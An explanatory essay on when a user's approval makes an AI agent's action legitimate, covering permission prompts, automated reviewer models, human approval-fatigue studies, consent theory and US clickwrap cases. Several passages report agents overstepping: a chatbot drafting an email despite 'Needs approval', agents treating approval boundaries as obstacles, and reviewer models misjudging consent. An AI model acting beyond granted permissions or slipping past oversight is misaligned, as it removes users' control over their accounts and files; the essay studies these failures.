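# When a user's approval makes an AI agent's risky action legitimate

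## How AI agents ask for permission and what an approval does

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages, buying things, deleting files and running commands. A chatbot only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can empty a folder or charge a card within seconds, so providers (the companies that supply agents) give users ways to allow or refuse its actions. Some requests for approval appear once, at sign-up, while others interrupt the user many times in an afternoon. People have long disputed when such approval counts in medicine, commerce and the law of agency (the law on one person acting for another), and the same disputes now arise over software that asks before it acts.

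Suppose a self-employed designer has an agent with access to her cloud storage, email and a payment card. She types "tidy my cloud storage and renew my web hosting". A few minutes later, the agent asks to delete a folder, buy a three-year hosting plan for €1,200, and email her clients. Her instruction didn't settle whether the agent could do any of these things, because tidying might mean sorting, renewing might mean one more year on the old plan, and she never mentioned clients.

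### From instruction to execution

The language model cannot delete the folder by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for Claude models. A developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take, and the model receives this list with the user's instruction. When the model "uses" a tool, it only produces a structured request, such as the name of the delete operation and the location of the folder. Ordinary software then runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request.

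A permission check runs after the model requests an action and before the software carries it out, so it can work without the model's cooperation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software around the model enforces the user's permission rules. Anthropic warns users that instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the "harness", the software around the model, including the tools, stored credentials and permission screens. E is the environment where the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. People who bear the consequences but delegated no authority are not part of U, and they need separate channels for notice, objection and remedy. In the example, U is the designer,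 not her clients, although one of the three requests directly concerns them.

One instruction also tends to produce many requests. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, points out that a single instruction can set off a long chain of dependent steps, and that a supervisor may see only the final output when the event that mattered was an earlier tool call. The designer sees three requests, but not the searches and comparisons that led the agent to choose that folder and that plan.

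### Where the user says yes

She first said yes before any folder was in question, when she accepted the provider's terms by using the service. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which cover the company's personal agents, called dots, the user is "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf", as well as for suitable oversight and for transactions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions" and have her acknowledge that these may not operate as she intended. They also cap Anthropic's liability, as far as the law allows, at $100 or six months of her payments, whichever is greater.

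Next she connects accounts, which determines what the agent can reach. How often it must ask is a separate setting, and users could easily confuse the two. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* cautions that changing an app's permission neither disconnects the app nor revokes access already granted. If a designer switches her storage from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask", she changes when the agent stops to ask her, but the storage stays connected.

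Standing rules are permissions set in advance for a class of actions. Claude Code sorts them into allow, ask and deny, and a deny rule always overrides the other two. ChatGPT's settings range from asking before everything to allowing everything, with settings in between that let it read or take "low-risk" actions without asking. The low-risk setting differs from the others because the user approves a class of actions she doesn't define. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need additional review are sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase, which cover all three of the designer's requests. Because OpenAI says only that such actions "may" need review, the software decides which ones do.

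A user can instead approve a plan, a described series of steps, before the agent starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches and writes a proposal, which the user can edit before accepting. When accepting the plan, the user also chooses who will check the steps. One option leaves the checking to automated review, and another has the user review each edit.

The most familiar layer of approval is the permission prompt, a card or line of text that describes one action for the user to allow or refuse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular way of asking. On a ChatGPT approval card, "Allow once" covers only the action shown, while "Always allow", where OpenAI offers it, also covers supported future actions. A designer who picks "Always allow" to dismiss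 a card about her folder has therefore also set a standing rule.

Finally, the user can leave the decisions to automated review, in which a second model checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that receives the user's messages and the agent's requests. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewing model to approve an action. OpenAI uses a separate agent for the same job in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reasons that the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

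A user who chooses automated review approves the reviewer but not the actions it later allows, most of which she will never see. Users also don't always choose it deliberately. When Anthropic introduced the feature, Claude Code asked the user for permission by default, and users accepted 93% of the prompts. In recent versions, automated review is the default for interactive sessions, and a user who has never changed the setting learns this from a notice when her first such session begins.

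### What the survey of permission systems found

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares researchers' proposals with commercial products, focusing on permissions that differ from user to user. A product-wide rule might allow passport details to be sent only to a recognized airline's website. That would be too strict for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency and too permissive for one who never wants to share a passport number.

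Between April and early June 2026, the researchers followed citations from influential papers and earlier surveys and found 30 candidates. They dropped nine that dealt with language models on their own, applied one policy to everybody or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed publications, twelve preprints and one open-source program. The researchers sorted these by how the user specifies a permission, how the software derives its internal policy from that, and what enforces the policy when the agent acts. Users specified permissions in plain language, from a menu, with security labels, by structured rules or in code.

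The middle step, where the system settles on a policy, is easy to overlook. If the designer writes "don't delete anything important", one system might keep her sentence as written, another might have a model compile it into a formal rule, and a third might predict her wishes from context without asking her. The resulting policy can be a poor match for her words even if the software enforces it perfectly.

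Michael and Roesner found three aims across the proposals. Twelve systems tried to spare the user effort, eleven specified formally grounded policies, and twelve enforced policies deterministically, meaning that fixed code or the user's own answer, rather than a model's judgment, decided each case. No system achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and only one treated the provider as a possible adversary. This last gap matters for consent because the provider writes the prompt and relies on the answer.

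To test the commercial products, the researchers opened new accounts, granted a few permissions, and set tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each setting, then tried to revoke the permissions. The table shows what they found in May and June 2026.

| Agent | What the user could set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Frequent prompts, but some actions under "Needs approval" ran without one |
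| Claude Cowork | Access to local folders | Prompts; old sessions kept their access, and the app offered no way to revoke it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A choice among fixed options | A prompt for every action under a permission policy |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | No prompts, even when it opened Gmail |
| Codex | Automated review on or off for the whole session | Prompts by default, automated review if switched on |

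Michael and Roesner think products tend toward one of two extremes: either the user faces constant prompts, or a model decides with little transparency and little room for the user to intervene. In the most striking case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log showed the request marked as needing no approval, and the chatbot said it had inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, and a walkthrough by two researchers cannot show how often this happens. Still, a user who chose that setting was wrong about when the software would ask her, and blocking the tool was the only setting that would have kept it from acting without her approval.

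The tension between the two extremes remains, but some of these details are out of date. For instance, Michael and Roesner found no advance approval in ChatGPT's chat mode, but OpenAI now offers it for some connected apps.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, participants cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, the designer's agent may have technical permission to delete files even though she only asked it to tidy.

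### Permitting, binding and shifting a loss

Suppose she clicks yes to all three requests. What has she done? At least three answers are possible, and they come apart.

When a user approves an agent's action, she may be permitting something that would otherwise wrong her. Erasing her files, for example, wrongs her unless she has agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent in medicine as this kind of legitimacy requirement, without which a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body or private sphere is impermissible, even when it would help her.

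The designer may be legally bound to the hosting company, which expects €1,200 once the purchase goes through, regardless of what passed between her and her software. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes the European position that an agent has no legal personality and merely expresses someone's will. Its click binds the user only if she gave it the authority to make the deal or led the other party to believe it had that authority.

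Or she may have accepted responsibility for a loss. If the folder held the only copy of a logo due on Friday, the provider can cite her approval and the terms she accepted at sign-up as reasons she should bear the loss.

An approval can permit an action, bind the user to an outsider, or make her bear the risk of a mistake, and it can do one of these without the others. Permitting the agent to delete the folder doesn't bind her to any outsider. If the provider had promised to refund mistaken purchases, she could permit the agent to buy the hosting plan and leave the risk of a mistake with the provider. If she had told the agent to spend no more than €200 and it bought the €1,200 plan anyway, the hosting company might still hold her to the contract if she had given it reason to believe the agent had authority to buy the plan. And if a fault makes the software erase her whole archive instead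 of the one folder, the sign-up terms may include a clause meant to leave the loss with her, even though she didn't permit that deletion.

She can let the agent use her account to email her clients, but she cannot give permission on their behalf, for example to share one client's details with another.

### When consent is valid

Philosophers and lawyers usually hold that an approval changes what others may do to the person who gave it only if that person was capable of deciding, was informed and chose voluntarily. The approval must also cover the act in question.

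Capacity means the ability to make this decision. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in the book chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, insist that capacity is always the ability to do a particular task. A patient may be able to weigh a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one. The designer can plainly choose a hosting plan. If the prompt showed her a shell command instead of a sentence, it would be less clear that she could judge it.

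Information concerns what the person consenting understands. Faden and Beauchamp differ here from the courts, which had come to treat informed consent as mainly a matter of disclosure. A doctor undergoing a familiar operation can give well-informed consent even if nobody has told her anything. The opposite case matters more for agents, where a prompt discloses everything but the user understands none of it. Voluntariness requires that others do not control the decision. Scope is what the approval covers. A person can authorize broadly, by general guidelines, or narrowly, for a single carefully described procedure. "Tidy my cloud storage" is broad enough to leave it unclear whether the user authorized the deletion.

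Meeting the first three conditions is not enough on Faden and Beauchamp's account, because a person can go along with a proposal without authorizing it. They compare this to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. Someone who authorizes an act uses her own authority to give another the right to do it, takes on some responsibility for the result, and understands that she is doing so. She takes on that responsibility on the assumption that the other party acts with due care, so a user who approves the deletion of one folder would not be responsible if the agent carelessly deleted the next. A user who clicks "Allow" because the work will not continue otherwise may be much closer to the child than one would think from the log of her clicks.

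They call this autonomous authorization and contrast it with a second meaning of informed consent, in which consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Consent can meet either definition without meeting the other. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol gives a kidney to her badly injured twin after long and careful thought. Her state's legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one, so her consent is legally ineffective even though she has autonomously authorized the operation. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient had not.

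Permission software is a very pure form of institutional rules, and it produces both kinds of mismatch between satisfying the rules and authorizing an action. A user who selects "Always allow" to make a card go away has satisfied the rule but may have authorized almost nothing in the fuller sense. Conversely, a programmer working under Claude Code's automated review may write "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) and mean exactly that, but the reviewer will keep blocking the action until the message also names the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch. The reviewer can also allow actions the user did not authorize. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that had slipped through, it found that the model had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent.

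Faden and Beauchamp compare sets of consent rules rather than demanding perfect autonomy. Other things equal, one set is morally better than another if it yields more autonomous authorizations, turns away fewer genuine ones, and lets through fewer that are not genuine. Rules may depart from this standard for reasons of cost or welfare, but whoever defends the departure bears the burden of proof. Faden and Beauchamp wrote about medicine and research and declined to stretch the term "informed consent" further, though they granted that the underlying idea could cover "hiring an agent" and hundreds of other daily acts. Applying their test to software is therefore an extension of their view, but a fairly natural one.

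*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) rejects autonomous authorization as the standard for valid consent in clinical research. It argues that validity depends on whether the party relying on the consent has dealt fairly with the person giving it. Suppose the card for the designer's hosting plan stated the price and the term clearly, nobody hurried her, and she clicked yes after misreading three years as three months. She gave no valid consent if that requires substantially understanding what she was authorizing, but if it requires fair dealing, the provider could reasonably go ahead on her click.

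## Whether people notice what they are approving

The designer who misread three years as three months did look at the card. Suppose instead that it appeared while she was answering an email, and she clicked the usual button without reading the card. If she never noticed the request, she can't have understood it. Researchers were studying how often people approve requests this way in other software long before AI agents existed.

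### Licence agreements and phone apps

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly, presumably because they had clicked through so many before. Since a click doesn't show whether someone has thought about the decision, the researchers used response times and visits to the online help as signs of thought.

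In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In their model, a user must notice a warning, understand it, believe it, care about it and then act on it, and a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. Most users failed at the first step, as only 17% of each group paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% of participants didn't know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a particular occasion when the permissions had made them cancel an installation.

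Android users saw that list once per app. A programmer using a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, by Anthropic's estimate, many of them for commands the model has just written.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a controlled experiment on these prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

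The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

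Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so the testers would have added very little as a second check.

The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains much of the decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each person would see the command. If people who click quickly also got through more prompts, more of them would have been among the testers who saw it late.

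Catch rates are also hard to interpret without false alarm rates, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every danger. Anthropic had earlier tested its automated reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain its 89% catch rate. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for the testers, but Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

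### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

That 3% comes from Anthropic's usage data, in which users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click reflexively. The rate is poor evidence of that, although they may well do so.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 100 and approves the rest, for an approval rate of 99.9%. A user who approves every harmless prompt but catches dangerous ones only at the testers' rate of 13.6% refuses about 14 prompts and approves about 86 dangerous ones, for an approval rate of 99.99%. The two approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the user misses most of the dangerous prompts.

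More generally, let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that a user catches, and *f* the share of harmless prompts she refuses. Her approval rate is 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*. When *d* is tiny, this rate depends almost entirely on *f* and hardly at all on *c*. At 97%, users refuse 30 prompts in 1,000. If only one of those 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of the refusals must have been for some other reason, such as the agent heading in a direction the user didn't want. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, or that the agents got better at proposing commands people want. To estimate *c*, someone has to show people prompts known to be dangerous and count how many they catch, as the experiment did.

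Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, a higher rate than for commands, and Anthropic reads the difference as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. They may well do so, since a plan describes the work as a whole and arrives when the user is thinking about the task. But even equally attentive users would reject more plans than commands, because a plan can be unsatisfactory in many ways without being dangerous, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes.

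The settings people choose are more revealing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same permission because the agent can put anything in the program. The share of users with their own rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips all prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

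Users who turn on automatic approval often can't notice a dangerous request because the software never shows it to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80. Users who turned it on accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

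Anthropic also compared harm in real use under manual and automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The rate under automated review was 2.4%, and it was also lower than the manual rate at every other severity level.

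This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode, and those who kept manual prompts may have had different habits or done riskier work. Flagged sessions are also unusual by definition, so neither percentage is the rate of harm in ordinary use. But these users, unlike the testers, were working on their own projects.

### Whether people protect their own files better

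An older experiment on online banking gives a very rough estimate of how much it matters that the testers had nothing of their own at stake. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to log in and carry out small tasks. Some used their own accounts, while others played the role of a customer with a test account. As the session went on, the researchers removed signs that the connection was secure, then replaced the login page with a warning that strongly discouraged continuing. Of the role-players, 22 of 35 (63%) entered the password anyway, compared with 8 of 22 (36%) among people using their own accounts. The groups were small, but across the missing signs and the warning together, people using their own accounts behaved more securely than the role-players (p = 0.037).

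Having something to lose raised the share who stopped at the warning from 37% to 64%, a factor of about 1.7. The same factor may not apply to permission prompts in a coding agent. If it did, human review's 13.6% would rise to about 23%, still far below the automated reviewer's 89%. Personal risk helped very little when the clue was less conspicuous. The bank had told its customers never to log in if a personal image was missing from the page, but 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts logged in without it.

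*Commentary on new usable security research* argued that even that study's results overstated how often people ignore security cues in real life, because the researchers had misunderstood the psychology of taking part in research. This objection applies at least as strongly to Anthropic's testers. People working in a test environment that somebody else built have good reason to think that no command there can do lasting damage. Some testers may have read the dangerous command and approved it for this reason. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners, 82.2% of respondents to the permission questions said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The lack of personal risk and the artificial setting suggest that users working on their own projects would catch more than 13.6%.

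Other features of the experiment could have led the testers to perform better than ordinary users would. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. They had only one session to get used to the prompts, while users have months. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's actions that go beyond what the user asked for often look like ordinary work.

People notice far more dangerous commands when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The data cover 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. Players knew to look for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. They missed about a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. Anthropic's testers,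 by contrast, missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the players volunteered for a game and lost points for mistakes. Still, a gap this large suggests that the testers missed many commands because they weren't looking for danger, rather than because they couldn't recognize it.

The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. For example, they blocked 45% of the time when shown a routine command that clears out old build files. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Someone who stayed that wary all day at work would get much less help from an agent.

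Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product containing the automated reviewer and published the experiment to justify making that reviewer the default. This matters more for the 89% than for the 13.6%, because the reviewer's score would be too high if the dangerous commands were of a kind it was built to recognize. An earlier version did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overreached in employees' sessions. The company acknowledged then that switching to automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

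In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison readily believed the result about people and agreed that confirmation fatigue is real, but he noted that the reviewer had still let 11% of the commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about another danger, malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. He also reproduced a chart whose caption calls the participants "paid developers", while the text of Anthropic's article calls them professional testers. If many of the participants weren't used to reading shell commands, experienced programmers should do better.

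The 13.6% figure would probably be different in another setting, and I expect it to be higher for careful programmers working on their own machines.

Research outside Anthropic has also found that people often approve dangerous or unwanted actions. In a 113-person experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

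### What practitioners say about their own attention

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the findings to write a survey. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 went on to the questions about permission requests. Just under half of them (47.7%) believed they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and a fifth said they approved by default.

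Repeated approval requests wore people down. One interviewee who did read each request called it "exhausting", and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. An interviewee who had initially worried about permissions "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

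Trust had a similar effect. About 32% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 57% were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. That is sensible for routine work, but a good record is weak evidence against rare dangers. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 50 in a row will all be safe about 95% of the time.

Deadlines could lead people to skip review altogether. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything", and that they would simply test the result and ship it.

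However, people give some requests more attention than others. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. This is a reasonable way to cope with too many prompts, as long as the dangerous ones look unusual. The researchers also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software that learns from past approvals could treat a tired user's habit as her preference.

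The survey relied on volunteers describing themselves, and people may not know how attentive they are. Of the respondents, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's testers did.

People who review an agent's code carefully, or who know about the risks, don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among everyone else, which isn't a significant difference. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely than others to approve without close review (70% against 43%). This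 association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. The sample wasn't representative, and the answers are self-reports.

### Reading a prompt without being able to judge it

Even a user who reads an approval prompt may learn very little from it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, which provides less information than other forms of approval. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. One such prompt was a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but the command's name doesn't indicate what the script will do.

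The command that players missed most often in Wauters's game worked the same way. It appeared to run a standard analysis, and players approved it 64.7% of the time. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script also sent data to an outside address. The players who approved it either hadn't read the history or hadn't understood it.

Closer inspection doesn't reliably solve this. In the experiment behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that didn't show on the surface. The researchers tracked participants' gaze, physiological signals and actions. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.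 Participants were checking finished work rather than answering permission prompts, but the results show that a user can inspect something and feel confident without knowing what she is accepting.

Of the 910 testers who approved the dangerous command, some probably never read it, some may have read it without understanding it, and some may have understood it but decided it could do no harm in a test environment. The software recorded the same approval for all of them. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, only the testers who understood the command could have given informed consent to it. Even an accurate log of approvals therefore cannot establish that the information condition was met.

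The fair transaction model is less strict because it requires only fair dealing. But a provider that has measured how rarely people refuse a dangerous command after 50 prompts has less excuse for treating the next approval as a considered decision.

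## When a click counts as agreement

Contract law can bind a person to a document she has never read. Under the objective theory of assent, courts judge agreement by what a person's conduct reasonably conveyed to the other side. If the designer sued the company behind her agent, the court would look at how she had accepted the company's terms and care little whether she had opened them.

A well-known American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which Virginia's highest court decided in 1954. Zehmer had been drinking with Lucy when he wrote an agreement on the back of a restaurant bill to sell his farm for $50,000, and he and his wife signed it. He later insisted that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because Lucy had reasonably taken him to be serious. People could not safely rely on signatures if a signer's private thoughts could undo them.

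The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, treats a person's conduct as assent only if she means to do what she does and knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may take it as agreement. She doesn't have to have read the terms. This is the source of the "duty to read", under which anyone who signs what is plainly a contract accepts its terms, and not having read them is no defence.

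A signature line makes it fairly obvious that a paper document is a contract, but when someone clicks a button on a website to start a free trial, the company may later claim that the click also accepted twenty pages of terms.

### The test for online terms

American courts deal with this problem through a two-part test. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, stated the version that later cases quote in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). Two women had visited websites that offered free samples and gift cards. After confirming a postcode or entering an address, each clicked a large green "Continue" button. The sentence "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions" appeared above the button in tiny grey type. Those terms required arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a lawsuit. When the women sued over telemarketing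 calls and texts, the companies asked the court to order arbitration.

Unless a company can show that the user actually knew about the terms, it must prove that it gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and that the user did something, such as clicking a button or ticking a box, that unambiguously showed her assent. The companies failed on both counts. The notice was barely legible, and its links were the same grey as the text around them. The companies also had not told the women that pressing "Continue" meant accepting anything. The Ninth Circuit held that clicking a button, "viewed in the abstract, does not signify a user's agreement to anything". A sentence such as "By clicking the Continue button, you agree" would have fixed the second problem.

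Courts routinely enforce terms when the user has ticked a box marked "I agree" (a "clickwrap"), and they usually refuse when the company relies on browsing alone (a "browsewrap"). Most disputes are about the "sign-in wrap", where a button does something else, such as start a subscription, and nearby text states that clicking it also accepts the terms. According to the National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026), recent decisions from four federal appeals courts and from California state appellate courts all require conspicuous notice and clear assent.

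### Screens that bound users and screens that didn't

In *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc.* (2025), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that a customer had never accepted the company's terms, although she had clicked through three screens that each linked to them. Katherine Chabolla had bought a discounted month of ClassPass, a subscription to gyms and fitness studios, in January 2020. ClassPass paused its charges when the pandemic closed the gyms, and she sued when it resumed them. On the first screen, the notice was below a "Sign up with Facebook" button, and someone signing up by email had no reason to read that far. The wording on the second was "By signing up you agree", but the only button was labelled "Continue". The third had "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labelled "Redeem now", and a nearby line about gift cards made it less clear what she was redeeming. The judges also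 held that the three faulty notices together did not amount to a proper one.

Judge Bybee dissented. He counted 98 words on the second screen, including the 13-word notice directly above the button. By the third screen Chabolla had entered her email address, name and card details, and he thought any reasonable user would have known she was entering a contract with terms attached.

Two months later, the Ninth Circuit decided *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025). Users had paid between $1 and $5 to ask an expert a question, and JustAnswer had enrolled them in a subscription that cost $46 to $60 a month. The company had changed its payment page over time, so the court examined several versions. Two did not establish agreement because the notice of the terms was small and too far from the button. The later versions had a sentence beginning "I agree" and a box that JustAnswer had already ticked, so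 the user only had to click "Connect now". These did not establish agreement either, because the company hadn't told users which action would count as acceptance. The court added that it might have decided differently if users had ticked the box themselves.

Ticking a box counted as agreement in the Ninth Circuit's *Massel v. Successfulmatch.com* (2025). Michael Massel had sued the dating site Millionaire Match over its handling of his biometric information. The lower court thought the links to the terms didn't stand out enough, but the appeals court reversed. The page was uncluttered, with an instruction to review the terms and tick an "Agree" box or be refused access. Massel had ticked the box, so he had to go to arbitration, and the court didn't need to know whether he had read the agreement.

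In 2026, a judge in the Northern District of California sent another case against ClassPass, *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*, to arbitration. Lindsey Blackburn had sued over credits that expired before members could use them. She had joined through her Facebook account in 2019 and restarted her membership in 2023. The judge distinguished Chabolla's case partly because Blackburn's first screen had the heading "Sign up" in bold, and partly because she had created an account.

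The table compares the wording of the notices with the buttons users clicked. It also includes a case about the video service Yippee, and the law professor Eric Goldman discusses that case alongside Massel's in *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (2025).

| Screen | Wording of the notice | Button or box | Terms binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClassPass (Chabolla), second screen | "By signing up you agree" | "Continue" | No |
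| ClassPass (Chabolla), third screen | "I agree" | "Redeem now" | No |
| JustAnswer, later versions | "I agree" | "Connect now" | No |
| Yippee | "By clicking below, you agree" | "Start subscription" | Yes |
| Millionaire Match | Review the terms, agree and tick | "Agree" box | Yes |
| ClassPass (Blackburn), sign-up | Refers to "sign up with Facebook" | "Continue with Facebook" | Yes |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the first, because both screens have a notice that refers to signing up and a button labelled "Continue". Bybee warned in his dissent that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results". Goldman, in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation*, thinks Blackburn's case supports this warning, since the same company won with similar screens from around the same time. He also objects that these rulings depend on what consumers notice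 and expect, but the judge in Blackburn's case cited no evidence about either.

The rules create uncertainty mostly for companies that have chosen not to interrupt a sale with a tick box. Bybee and Goldman both accept that a separate "I agree" step would remove most of it.

Judge Nelson raised a more basic objection in *Godun*. He wrote the court's opinion, which followed its precedents, and a separate one arguing that those precedents were wrong. Under the traditional objective theory, a court infers assent from everything the parties said and did, and no company has to spell out what a click means. For that reason, the federal appeals court in New York has accepted a bare "I agree" above a button. Nelson is probably right about the history. But the stricter rule makes a click better evidence of agreement, because a user who has been told what the click means can less easily claim that she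 meant something else.

### Why an unread form binds anyone

A user who ticks the box accepts the terms as a whole. It is harder to explain why that should commit her to a particular clause she knows nothing about.

Friedrich Kessler's article *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943) gave the classic account of the problem. Standard forms make mass distribution cheaper, and Kessler didn't want to abolish them. But the firm that writes the form usually has the stronger position. The customer often can't shop around for better terms, because the firm has a monopoly or its competitors use the same clauses, so she "adheres" to the terms or does without. Kessler thought freedom of contract allowed such firms to legislate for their customers. He wanted judges to consider openly what the weaker party could legitimately expect, instead of reaching fair results through strained readings of the text. *Getting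 a Bad Wrap* (2025), a survey of a decade of California cases, classes both clickwraps and sign-in wraps as contracts of adhesion, because the buyer can only take them or leave them.

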